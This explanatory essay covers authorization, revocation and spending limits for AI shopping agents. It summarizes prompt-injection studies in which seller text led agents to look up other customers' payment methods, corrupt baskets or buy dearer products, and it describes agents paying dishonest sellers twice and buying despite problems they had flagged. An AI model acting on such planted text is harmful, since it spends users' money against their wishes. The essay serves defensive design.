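For an agent that makes 2 purchases a minute with 15-minute tokens and a notice delay of 1 minute, the result is 2 × (15 + 1) = 32 purchases, or $640 at $20 each. The table keeps the notice delay at 1 minute and varies the token's lifetime. Its last column gives the expected number of purchases for the household assistant at its normal pace.

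| Token lifetime | Purchases after cancellation, at 2 a minute | Cost at $20 each | Purchases at 14 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | $240 | 0.002 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | $640 | 0.005 |
| 1 hour | 122 | $2,440 | 0.02 |
| 24 hours | 2,882 | $57,640 | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 86,402 | $1,728,040 | 14 |

A household assistant that works normally spends so slowly that even a day-long token does little harm. A malfunctioning assistant, or a thief with its token, can spend much faster, but an enforced spending limit stops either one well before the token expires. With $80 left, either can make only four $20 purchases, however long the token lasts, provided that every payment counts towards the same total.

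These figures are upper bounds. If the agent renews its token only when the old one expires, the user will on average cancel halfway through a token's life. The 15-minute case then allows about 17 purchases, or $340. But a thief has an incentive to renew early, so a bank should plan for 32 purchases.

The formula also covers only the time after somebody decides to cancel. An agent that goes wrong at midnight could make 960 purchases by eight in the morning, while the user is asleep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including leaked credentials, unusual patterns of requests, detected prompt injection and a change to the agent's model. It also distinguishes a suspended agent from a retired one. Suspension seems the better automatic response, because an unusual pattern may have a harmless cause, such as the owner planning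 a party.

Tokens that expire sooner need more renewals. An agent that is always on would need 96 renewals a day with 15-minute tokens and 288 with 5-minute tokens. For ten million such agents, issuers would handle about 11,000 renewals a second with 15-minute tokens, or 33,000 with 5-minute tokens. Let's Encrypt's status service handled more than 140,000 requests a second at its peak, so the volume looks manageable. Reliability is a bigger concern, since an issuer that goes down for longer than a token's lifetime stops every agent that depends on it.

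### Tokens that run out after a number of uses

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues against limiting a token by time, because a faster agent does more damage in the same number of minutes. A token could instead be valid for a fixed number of uses, *n*. After that, the agent must ask the issuer for a new token, and the issuer refuses if the user has withdrawn the agent's authority. Once the issuer revokes the authority, the agent can act at most *n* more times with that token, however fast it is.

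Parakhin, who works at Okta, simulated four methods of revoking authority. The first broadcasts each revocation immediately. The others use tokens that expire after a set time, regular checks with the issuer, and tokens that work only a fixed number of times. The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions over ten runs.

| Method | Fast sales-data agent | Chain of payment agents | Agents that start to misbehave |
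|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate broadcast | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Time-limited token | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Regular checks | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Fixed-use token | 50 | 32.3 | 16 |

The sales-data agent acted 100 times in each step of simulated time. Its time-limited token lasted 60 steps and its fixed-use token allowed 50 actions, so the results of 6,000 and 50 actions follow directly from the settings. A time-limited token that lasted half a step would also have allowed 50 actions. The simulation can't show which settings a company would choose.

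Fixed-use tokens were not the best method in the payment case because the agents acted at most once a step, so a 60-use token took at least 60 steps to run out. The time-limited tokens had only 20 of their 120 steps left at revocation, which made that method look better than it would have with newer tokens. In the third case, the time-limited tokens lasted 3,000 steps but the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire. Regular checks did best there because they were frequent. Parakhin recommends immediate broadcast for financial transactions and fixed-use tokens for very fast automated requests.

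For an agent that makes 2 purchases a minute, a five-use token would still be much better than a 15-minute one. The agent could make 2 purchases during the 1-minute delay before the issuer is notified, and 5 more with a newly renewed token. Those 7 purchases would total $140, compared with $640 under the 15-minute token. But the household assistant makes only 14 purchases a month, so it could still be using a five-use token 11 days after the owner dismissed it. A token that expires after five uses or 15 minutes, whichever comes first, would suit both agents.

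Frequent renewal slows the agent here too. If each renewal takes as long as one action, a 50-use token adds 2% to the agent's work and a ten-use token adds 10%. Both are small increases for payments. The wallet company, not the agent, should count the uses. The token also needs a limit on the amount, because an intruder can save the remaining uses for the largest purchases.

### Cancelling one link in a chain of agents

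Agents can pass their authority on to other agents, so a cancellation may have to reach agents the user has never heard of. Bucci and colleagues want every link in this chain of delegation to be separately revocable, except while a network failure cuts off part of the chain. It isn't always obvious which agents should lose authority when one link is revoked.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a bank account, and each has an assistant. Both assistants have allowed the same bargain-hunting agent to spend from the account. That agent uses a delivery agent run by another company. Ana now withdraws her assistant's permission to use the bargain-hunting agent.

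The simplest rule cancels every agent below the broken link. The bargain hunter and the delivery agent would both stop, even though Ben still wants them. A second rule cancels only the agents in one company's records. If Ben had never been involved, that rule would stop the bargain hunter, but the other company's delivery agent could still spend money without anyone's authorization.

VERA, the system that Liu, Yu and Jiang propose, starts from the account holders and follows every link that is still valid. An agent loses its authority only if no route leads to it any more. If *G* is the whole network of permissions and *e* is the cancelled link, the agents that lose authority are

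reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

that is, those with a route before the cancellation but not after it. When Ana cancels, the set is empty, because both agents still have a route through Ben's assistant.

If Ben cancels at the same moment, a system that handles the two requests separately can wrongly leave the bargain hunter with its authority, because it checks each cancellation as if the other person's link were still in place. VERA avoids this by removing both links before it looks for routes. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated groups of cancellations, handling the cancellations separately missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

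Liu and colleagues also tried VERA on recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. In all 320 cancellations where the shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent, while the rule that cancels everything below stopped it. The rule limited to one company's records missed agents in all 880 cases where authority crossed into another company. The researchers designed these workflows, so the tests don't show how common such networks are.

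VERA's rule also reflects a judgment about what users want. Ana may want the bargain hunter off the joint account even if Ben disagrees. If the bank required both of them to approve an agent, either should be able to revoke that approval alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts need a different rule.

VERA determines who should lose authority but doesn't send out that decision, so the exposure formula still applies. A long chain can also slow checking. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes a design that can cut off any branch of a chain, but its checking delay grows with the chain's depth.

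### The order that is already in a queue

Even if every company learns of a cancellation at once, an order may already be on its way. Suppose the assistant orders dishwasher tablets at nine in the evening, to be paid for at midnight when a discount starts. The wallet company accepts the instruction and puts it in a queue. At ten, the owner cancels everything, and the app reports success three times. The $14 can still go out at midnight:

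| What the app reports | Why the order can still complete |
|---|---|
| Task cancelled | The other system has acknowledged a request to stop, which doesn't prove that all the work has stopped |
| Program ended | The order is now on the wallet company's computers |
| Token revoked | The wallet company checked the token at nine and won't check it again at midnight |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) centres on a case like this. Zhu and Wang want a company to be able to prove that cancelled authority can no longer cause any new action, a state they call *authorisation quiescence*. Their method begins with a *cut*. The issuer numbers each generation of the owner's authority, and at ten o'clock it permanently records that, say, generation 7 is over. From then on, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under generation 7. The issuer also fixes a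 list of every system where an order from that generation might be waiting.

The cut doesn't stop the payment for the tablets, because the wallet company has already accepted the order. Stopping it requires a *fence*, a rule at each company that can release money or goods. The rule makes the company refuse anything from generation 7 at the last moment when it still can. The wallet company therefore has to check the tablet order's generation at midnight, just before it pays.

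Some orders will get through before a company installs its fence. The company has to give a signed receipt for each of these, so that nobody can add another later. An order travelling between two companies can also be missed, because the sender can truthfully report that it has sent everything and the receiver that it has nothing waiting. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique number and require a record that it was sent and of what happened to it.

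If Ana's authority is withdrawn, an order that was also made under Ben's authority doesn't have to be cancelled. The system can check the order again and reissue it under Ben's permission alone, as long as the order itself doesn't change.

A separate program then examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent.* Every fence is in place, and the records account for every order and message.
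- *Not quiescent.* The evidence shows something still live, such as an order in a queue.
- *Indeterminate.* Evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because one company didn't answer.

The verdict never changes to "quiescent" by default, however long a company stays silent. This is the opposite of the browsers' soft-fail, and it is the paper's most useful idea for payments. An app that showed "we can't confirm that this has stopped" would give the owner a reason to call the bank.

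Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 cases, and all 17 gave the expected outcome, which for some was failure. When the controller only sent a cancellation, the late action went through in both cases. It also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system refused the late action in two out of two cases, and again after a restart and when an out-of-date process tried to act. All these cases used the same kind of scheduled action, so the comparison is good evidence that the fence stops the late action.

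The researchers also wrote a second program to check the records of each test, and its results matched all 17 of the originals. They then altered records in 44 ways, recalculating the hashes each time so that a hash mismatch wouldn't reveal the tampering. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

The tests ran on a local system, with no real payment company, network request or money. The actions were only inert records, and the same researchers chose both the cases and the alterations. Their mathematical proof covers more situations, but it assumes that the list of systems is complete and that every company enforces its fence. If a shop offers no way to look up an order or block it, the verdict remains "indeterminate".

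The household could avoid much of this by sending all its payments through one wallet company, because only that company would then need to block the assistant's payments. But if the assistant signed up for monthly deliveries on the owner's ordinary card, the shop can keep charging the card after the assistant's authority is withdrawn, so the owner has to cancel the subscription as well.

### Getting money back is a separate job

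Zhu and Wang's best verdict guarantees that nothing new will happen under the old authority. It doesn't reverse an order that went through before the fence, and they treat compensation as a separate process that needs its own authority. So an owner who withdraws all the assistant's powers at ten also withdraws its power to cancel what it ordered at nine, or to ask for a refund.

A better "stop" button would end the assistant's authority to spend but let it cancel orders and return goods for a few days. That suits an owner who has found a cheaper assistant. An owner who suspects that an intruder controls the assistant should withdraw all of its authority and contact the shops directly, because the intruder could also cancel orders the owner wants.

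Card payments take time to settle, so a shop that learns quickly that an agent's authority has been withdrawn can often cancel the order before it ships and never collect the money. Once the shop has collected the money, the owner has to seek a refund or dispute the charge.

The owner also needs evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a design that keeps a retired agent's records instead of deleting them with its permissions. A record of when each company learned of the cancellation would help settle the legal question of who pays for an order placed after it.

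Revoking an agent's credential doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. Parakhin gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records. For the same reason, if the assistant has seen the owner's ordinary card number, the owner should ask the bank for a new number.

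## Does a valid permission show what the user wanted

An owner cancels an assistant's authority only after noticing a problem, and a bad purchase may not look wrong. Suppose the household assistant orders a $19 box of dishwasher tablets. The order passes every check because the shop is one of the three the owner named, the price is under $20, the month's total is under $200, and the right program placed the order.

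The order could still be wrong. The tablets might contain a fragrance that someone in the house is allergic to. The assistant might have skipped the usual $14 box because it read a false claim that the shop no longer sold it. Or this might be the tenth box this month, which the permission would allow because ten boxes at $19 come to only $190.

The bank may see only what the agent spent, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. Even with the signed mandate, the bank would know the owner's limits but not which tablets the owner wanted.

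### Vague words, misreadings and steering

The same $19 order for scented tablets can result from three different failures. The owner may have asked for "household supplies" without specifying fragrance. The agent may have misread a clear instruction, such as "fragrance-free". Or a seller may have steered the agent with text on the product page. The payment record is identical in all three cases, so telling them apart would require the owner's original instruction and a copy of the page as the agent read it.

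People often give each other vague instructions too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how experienced staff give juniors incomplete requests because they overestimate what the juniors know. An agent can try to fill the gaps, but people differ in what they would want it to do.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine being a particular shopper and decide how far an agent could go without asking. The 270 invented cases covered clothes and hotel rooms. Even when the product suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal and the shopper could return or cancel the purchase, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. They also agreed little with one another, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect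 agreement.

The researchers gave similar cases to 16 AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. When the instructions left the decision to the models, they bought in 91% to 99% of cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the shopper's limit. At 120% of the limit, they almost never bought. They also bought in 89% of cases where the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. So the models followed the written limit, but price differences below it had little effect on whether they bought. An owner who sets a $20 ceiling may get an assistant that is about as likely to buy at $19 as at $14.

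Models made some of the bad purchases after correctly identifying a problem with the evidence. In 60% of the cases where they bought despite missing or conflicting information about the product, they had reported that problem themselves.

### Sellers who steer the agent

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) contains the first published prompt-injection tests of AP2, the payment protocol that relies on signed mandates. The tests, run in January on version 0.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, are already out of date. Instructions hidden in a product description got that product ranked first in all ten trials, and the signatures stayed valid.

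Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test in September on AP2's sample shopping agent, version 0.2. Two of their attacks planted instructions in a seller's text. A third planted only a false claim that made a cheaper product look unavailable or outdated.

| Aim of the planted text | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% |
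| Corrupt the contents of the basket | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% |
| Move the agent to a dearer product, using a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| The same false claim | GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| The same false claim | Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

The researchers reworded their attacks over three rounds, raising the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%, so these rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve. The rates for the false claim count recommendations, which a shopper would still have to approve in the sample agent's setup, but the household assistant has no shopper watching. All three companies have since released newer models.

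A false claim is harder for an agent to resist than an instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds on a web page, but a shopping agent is supposed to consider a notice that an item is out of stock. Claude Opus 5 usually checked the claim, for example by asking the seller whether the item was available.

Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same text from a web page, it followed the claim in 12 of 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page didn't contain the claim. There were few trials, but the contrast is clear, and an agent normally gets a seller's text by fetching it.

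Sellers don't have to lie to influence an agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested models on pairs of matched products, one of which had an extra sentence in its listing, such as a best-seller claim. The researchers raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, each of six kinds of sentence led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a seller could add a sentence and charge $17 for a $14 box, still under the owner's limit. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now old. A true best-seller claim is also useful information, so no mandate could easily separate persuasion from information here.

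An agent's operator may have its own reasons to steer a purchase. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a shopping agent that asks its user a question before choosing. In 40 simulated cases, the agent picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question slanted towards that product's strengths. The slanted question made 12 choices worse and none better, yet every purchase stayed within the budget. Real users might answer differently, but one who answered the slanted question honestly would probably not suspect that it had affected the choice.

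### Markets where the seller is software too

A dishonest selling agent can try many things that a fixed product page can't, such as asking for payment twice. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) was an early simulated market for studying such dealings, in which customers' agents ordered food from restaurants' agents, some of which tried persuasion, fake credentials or prompt injection. Louck and colleagues later tested their own false claim in a marketplace where one agent chooses among others. The agent's choice changed in 29 of 30 trials with the claim and in none of 30 without it.

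*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers with real stablecoin payments. Of the 80 payment tasks, 26 centred on dishonest sellers. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 without a payment or budget error. Nine of the 12 fell for at least one trap.

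When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, paid all nine. Sonnet also passed all 27 tasks about staying within a budget but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers. An agent's record of respecting limits is therefore weak evidence that it will notice a dishonest seller. An operator that switched to a smaller model to save money could expose its users to more bad purchases even if the agent stayed within every limit.

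The researchers work for the company that runs the system they used to test the models, and they ran each task only once per model. Their scoring also shows how hard it is to define a good purchase. In one task, Sonnet paid a seller $0.001 a second time for the same data and failed. Opus refused to pay again, bought the data elsewhere for $0.010 and passed, although it spent $0.022 in total against Sonnet's $0.013. A user who cared only about cost would have preferred Sonnet's choice.

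### What narrower mandates stop

Louck and colleagues checked whether AP2's own limits would have blocked purchases that 27 models made after reading false claims. A list of allowed payees would have stopped all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling at the requested price would have stopped all 534 inflated charges, but none of the 597 orders with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. A tight ceiling would also have stopped all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous budget alone would not have.

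These are strong results for simple rules, but the sample agent for shoppers who are present sets no such limits. An approved payee may also be the wrong one to pay. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark that attacks agents in a simulated bank, recorded only 25 transfers to recipients who weren't permitted in 34,972 attempts at one level, but it warns that a payment to an approved recipient doesn't show that the request behind it was legitimate.

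A limit must also stay the same between the user's request and the signed mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them high-risk. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller says in its terms that checkout may need a limit of up to $80, and its quote names no payee. An update has weakened the agent that should catch such changes, so the mandate allows $80 and any payee. The user accepts the seller's explanation and signs. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

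Tighter limits are less convenient. A $15 limit on tablets would block the $19 box, but it would also block the usual box after an ordinary price rise to $15.50. A list of exact product numbers would need updating whenever a manufacturer changed a product.

### Limits that follow a series of purchases

If an agent orders ten boxes of tablets one at a time, checking each order separately can't catch the excess. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) lists frauds that exploit the same weakness, including duplicate billing, splitting one large payment into smaller ones, and behaving well until the victim allows larger payments. Identity checks don't help when the authorised party causes the loss.

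Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested a check that considers an agent's history. The test used 500 financial requests, each acceptable by itself. A check without memory approved all 500, while the one with memory approved two, then began referring requests for review, and refused them after 11 actions.

That setting would be far too strict for a household that makes 14 purchases a month. Fernandez also found that an early version counted unrelated activities together, so a burst of harmless requests could block a valuable one elsewhere. A later version counts each type of action on each resource separately, but it also counts each agent separately, so ten agents could get 20 approvals where one gets two. An attacker who knows the rules can also keep every request just within them. The household could use a simpler rule, such as letting the assistant buy one box of tablets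 every three weeks and having it ask the owner before buying more, though this would occasionally delay a box the family needed after a party.

Counting payments can help even where there is already a cap on the amount. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent with four payments to make, which in dollars might be one of $12,000 and three of $4,000. The company approves one alternative recipient for each payment, but expects to change the recipient of at most one. It then decides to send the $12,000 to the alternative recipient. Until the payment system receives this decision, a compromised agent can mix old and new instructions, all properly signed.

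A cap on the total paid to alternative recipients would have to be $12,000, because the company might change the recipient of its largest payment. The agent could then send $12,000 to the old recipient and $4,000 to each of the three unwanted alternatives, so all $24,000 would go to the wrong recipients. If the system instead allowed only one payment to an alternative recipient, the worst-case loss would be $12,000 + $4,000 = $16,000. Waiting until the system can verify the current plan would prevent any loss, but payments due before then would be late. On more realistic sets of payments, limiting the number of payments to alternative recipients reduced the worst-case loss by 3% to 17% compared with the cap.

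### Asking only about unusual purchases

An agent could buy routine goods on its own and ask the user about unusual purchases, but someone has to define "unusual". Louck and colleagues tested a rule that makes the agent ask whenever it picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule flagged all 68 purchases that their false claim had changed. It also flagged all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight where the user had stated one.

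They present a stated budget as a way to avoid needless questions. But if the household's $20 limit counts as approval for anything cheaper, the assistant can switch from the $14 box to the $19 one without asking. The owner should be able to set both a ceiling of $20 and a usual price of $14, above which the assistant must ask.

Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model check whether the product information answered the shopper's stated concern. This check stopped every automatic purchase where the information was missing or conflicting. It required 181 confirmations, while always asking would have required 657. But the researchers wrote the product information themselves, and the check did not cover other problems, such as a poor match for the shopper's taste.

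An agent could also learn when a particular person wants to be asked. Given 30 to 40 of a person's decisions, a simple statistical model predicted with 79% median accuracy whether that person would allow other automatic purchases. The household's owner would have to answer every request for two to three months to supply that many decisions. Decisions about clothes also did little to help the model predict decisions about hotel rooms.

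Asking users for permission doesn't guarantee that they will refuse an action that goes beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked about. For example, 61% of those asked in this group approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, compared with 35% in the group that decided on each action.

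The rules reduced the average number of questions from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time, because people had to set them first. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized experiment. Someone offered travel insurance may sincerely decide they want it. But if people tend to accept whatever an agent suggests, their approval is weak evidence that they wanted it beforehand.

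### Keeping a seller's text away from the controls

Aviv and colleagues want agents to treat a seller's text only as information. A shop could state a delivery fee, but its text couldn't raise the owner's spending limit or remove a restriction on who can be paid. Ordinary code would compare the mandate with the owner's limits, and the approval screen would show the exact maximum and warn if the mandate allowed payment to anyone.

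Louck and colleagues apply the same idea to accounts and baskets. In their design, the wallet company identifies the customer's account from the login session, so planted text can't make the agent name another customer. Other checks compare the basket with the products and prices that the shop displayed, which catches hidden extras that a price ceiling misses. These checks raised no false alarms in the researchers' tests, so the burden falls mainly on the companies that have to install them.

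But an agent can't choose a product without reading about it. The basket checks accepted all 68 purchases that the false claim had changed, because each basket contained a real product at its displayed price. An agent that ignored descriptions and compared only price, size and product number would be harder to fool, but it could miss that the tablets were scented.

### Time to change one's mind

A delay gives the owner a chance to catch a mistake the agent missed. The shop could hold each order for a day and send the owner a message with a cancel button. The wait matters little for tablets, but the owner could lose a discount or the last concert ticket, and the delay doesn't help if the owner ignores the message. Holding only orders for products the owner hasn't bought before, or at unusually high prices, would interrupt fewer purchases.

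The law in some places already provides a longer period. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, though not from hotel bookings for fixed dates. For cheap goods, return postage may cancel most of the benefit. If postage is $8, as in the clothing cases that Shimizu and colleagues used, returning a $14 box recovers only $6.

Irreversible purchases need a stricter rule beforehand, as Tomašev and colleagues also argue. A prompt isn't enough to enforce that rule. In Shimizu and colleagues' tests, models declined to buy non-returnable clothes automatically in 92% of cases under the most cautious instruction, but only 17% under the most permissive. A rule in the wallet company's software would apply however the prompt was worded, but shops would have to label non-returnable goods in a form that software can read.

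### Harms that limits can bound

The household's limits put a ceiling on some losses, provided that the mandate states them correctly and every payment goes through a company that enforces them:

| Harm | Limit that bounds it | Most that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a stranger | List of three shops | Nothing, if the company checks the payee |
| Overcharging for the $14 box | $20 a purchase | $6 extra per box |
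| A run of unneeded purchases | $200 a month, or a limit on quantity | $200 a month, or less with a quantity limit |
| Wrong product at an allowed price | Exact product numbers, if the owner lists them | The price of the product, plus any harm it causes |

Limits help least with the last row. They cap what the agent spends, but the harm may be much greater than the price. A $19 box could set off an allergic reaction, and a cheap ticket for the wrong day could ruin a holiday. To prevent such harm, the agent has to understand what the purchase is for, check doubtful claims and ask when the user's instructions don't cover the case. The strongest current models already do well on some of these tasks, but the bank and the shop can't tell from a mandate whether the agent used any judgement.

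## Do registries keep bad agents out, and who controls them

A shop can't tell from a mandate whether an agent is competent, but registries such as Visa's and Mastercard's are meant to let it deal only with agents whose operators it can find. A registry can keep bad agents out only if honest agents present a credential that others can't copy and shops check it, and neither practice is common yet.

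### False names and missing names

To test how many websites block impostors, the security company DataDome sent 698,214 sites a request with a text label copied from ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI agent. According to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, 79.7% of the sites let the request through and 17.8% blocked it. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that the real agent uses, so the sites could have detected the fake by checking the request's address against that list.

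The test is weaker evidence about fraud. DataDome measured whether sites let a request through, not whether an impostor could log in or pay. Many of the sites probably let any visitor read a page, in which case the false name made no difference. DataDome also sells the checks that these sites lacked.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which a program gives an honest but unfamiliar name. The researchers sent two programs that openly identified themselves and their operator to 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors list as clients. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The honest but unfamiliar programs did about as badly as a program falsely identifying itself as ChatGPT. The two samples differ too much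 for a close comparison, but nothing in them suggests that identifying oneself honestly helps.

The researchers also examined four large merchants in detail. Three refused both programs on their offer pages, yet served an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. Four merchants is a very small sample, but an agent maker whose agent was treated the same way would have a good reason to let it pass as a person.

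Some agents already identify themselves to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Seven had a stable label and published addresses that a site could verify. The other 23, or 77%, published no such details, which roughly fits DataDome's estimate that 80% of agents don't identify themselves properly. Six looked like ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The researchers relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so some may do more than their makers report.

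Meta's agent, Muse, is newer than that index. Fingerprint, a company that sells visitor detection, reports that Muse presents no verifiable identity and suppresses the signals that most websites use to recognise automation. Fingerprint's software labels Muse "bad" for that reason alone, though the company says the label doesn't by itself indicate malice. A shop that blocked everything with this label would turn away honest customers as well as thieves.

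PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* surveyed 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Only 23% said they could clearly identify both AI traffic and the purchases that came from it. Another 21% could recognise the traffic but not connect it to purchases, according to PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage*. A Visa company commissioned the survey, and Visa offers a way to recognise agents.

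PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce* gives a much higher figure, with almost 95% of businesses reporting at least partial visibility of agents. The wording probably explains most of the gap, since "partial" is much easier to claim than "clearly". Both surveys also rely on merchants' own reports, which leave out any agents the merchants didn't notice.

### What a verified name is good for

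None of these studies measured whether fraud fell after shops began checking identities, so the case for registries rests mainly on reasoning. A shop that verifies signatures can turn away an agent that a card network has expelled, and it can trace a disputed order to an operator.

Whether registration also deters fraud depends on how much an expelled operator must pay to register again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonest operator can overcharge 500 households by $20 each, making $10,000 before a network expels it. If it can register under a new name for $100, it will do so and repeat the fraud. If each registration requires a $15,000 deposit that the operator forfeits for fraud, it loses $5,000 every time. Expulsion would hardly deter fraud on the open ledgers, where anyone can register for almost nothing.

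Verifying an agent's identity doesn't ensure that it behaves well. DataDome concedes that a compromised agent with valid credentials will pass every identity check. Its researchers have also seen attackers use ChatGPT's infrastructure against a website, and checking only the sender's address would not have stopped them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a valid signature doesn't show that an AI model took part.

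According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents after seeing exposed personal information, account changes, unintended purchases and misuse of its frequent-flyer scheme. A registry might have helped the airline find out whose agents were responsible, but it would not have stopped a registered agent from booking the wrong flight.

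Supporters of registries reply that an identity check is only the start. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Johnny Ayers, chief executive of the identity company Socure, wants someone to be accountable for every action an agent takes, and wants its behaviour continuously monitored against what it is allowed to do. Monitoring could catch an agent that starts misbehaving after it is registered, which a check at registration can't. But whoever monitors purchases has to see them, so a registry that monitors more to prevent fraud also gives its owner more information about households.

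### When one company keeps the list

Cloudflare already runs lists of this kind. Operators fill in a form to apply for either the "signed agents" or the "verified bots" list, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*.

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited websites sit behind Cloudflare's network. Site owners can change their settings, but many will keep the defaults. Cloudflare has used that influence before, when it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites. If it refused the household assistant's operator, the assistant might lose access to a large part of the market even though no shop had decided to exclude it.

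A central registry carries several risks:

- *Privacy.* If a shop asks the registry about the assistant before every order, the registry's owner learns where the household shops and when. A query from a pharmacy or a clinic reveals a lot by itself. The risk is smaller if shops keep copies of the agents' public keys, as Visa's design allows, and Visa sees its own card payments anyway.
- *Fees.* A charge of five cents a check would add less than 0.4% to a $14 box of tablets, but it would be five times the price of a one-cent price comparison.
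- *Exclusion.* A large company can easily spend months on an application, while a small developer may run out of money. In the security company Darwinium's survey, 31% of organisations blocked agents unless they had explicitly allowed them, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. A developer that no registry lists would presumably find most of these closed.
- *Favouritism.* A registry's owner that also makes agents could approve its own in a day and a rival's in six months. It would never have to refuse the rival.
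- *Outages.* If shops need a live answer, an hour's failure stops every registered agent for an hour. Shops that keep a copy of the list can carry on, but they may admit an agent that the registry removed after they made the copy.

The best argument for a central list is that it gives everyone one place to cut off a bad agent. Suppose 100,000 households use the same assistant, and each makes 14 purchases a month at $14 each. Together they make about 1,900 purchases an hour, worth about $27,000. If an intruder takes over the operator's servers, each hour spent warning shops one by one could be expensive. A central list also gives shops one company to ask who is accountable for an agent.

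Shoppers don't seem to care much about certification. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 22% of consumers named certification by a trusted network or brand as a condition for trusting an agent, the lowest share for any of the 11 conditions offered. Human support when something goes wrong came first, at 40%. Shops may still want certified agents because they handle the disputes.

### Several issuers and a shared trust list

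A bank, a government agency, a card network and an independent auditor could each check operators and issue credentials, so admission wouldn't have to depend on a single company. Shops would then need a *trust list*, a signed file naming the issuers whose credentials they should accept. When the household assistant presented its credential, the shop would check the signature and look for the issuer on the shop's own copy of the list. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, wants airlines and passport offices to be issuers for travel.

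| | One central registry | Several issuers and a trust list |
|---|---|---|
| Who can learn where the household shops | The registry's owner, if shops ask about each order | No issuer, if shops check copies of the lists |
| A developer that one company refuses | Has nowhere else to apply | Can apply to another issuer |
| A bad agent | One decision cuts it off | Every issuer that vouched for it has to act |
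| Careless admission | Depends on one company's standards | Depends on the laxest issuer's standards |

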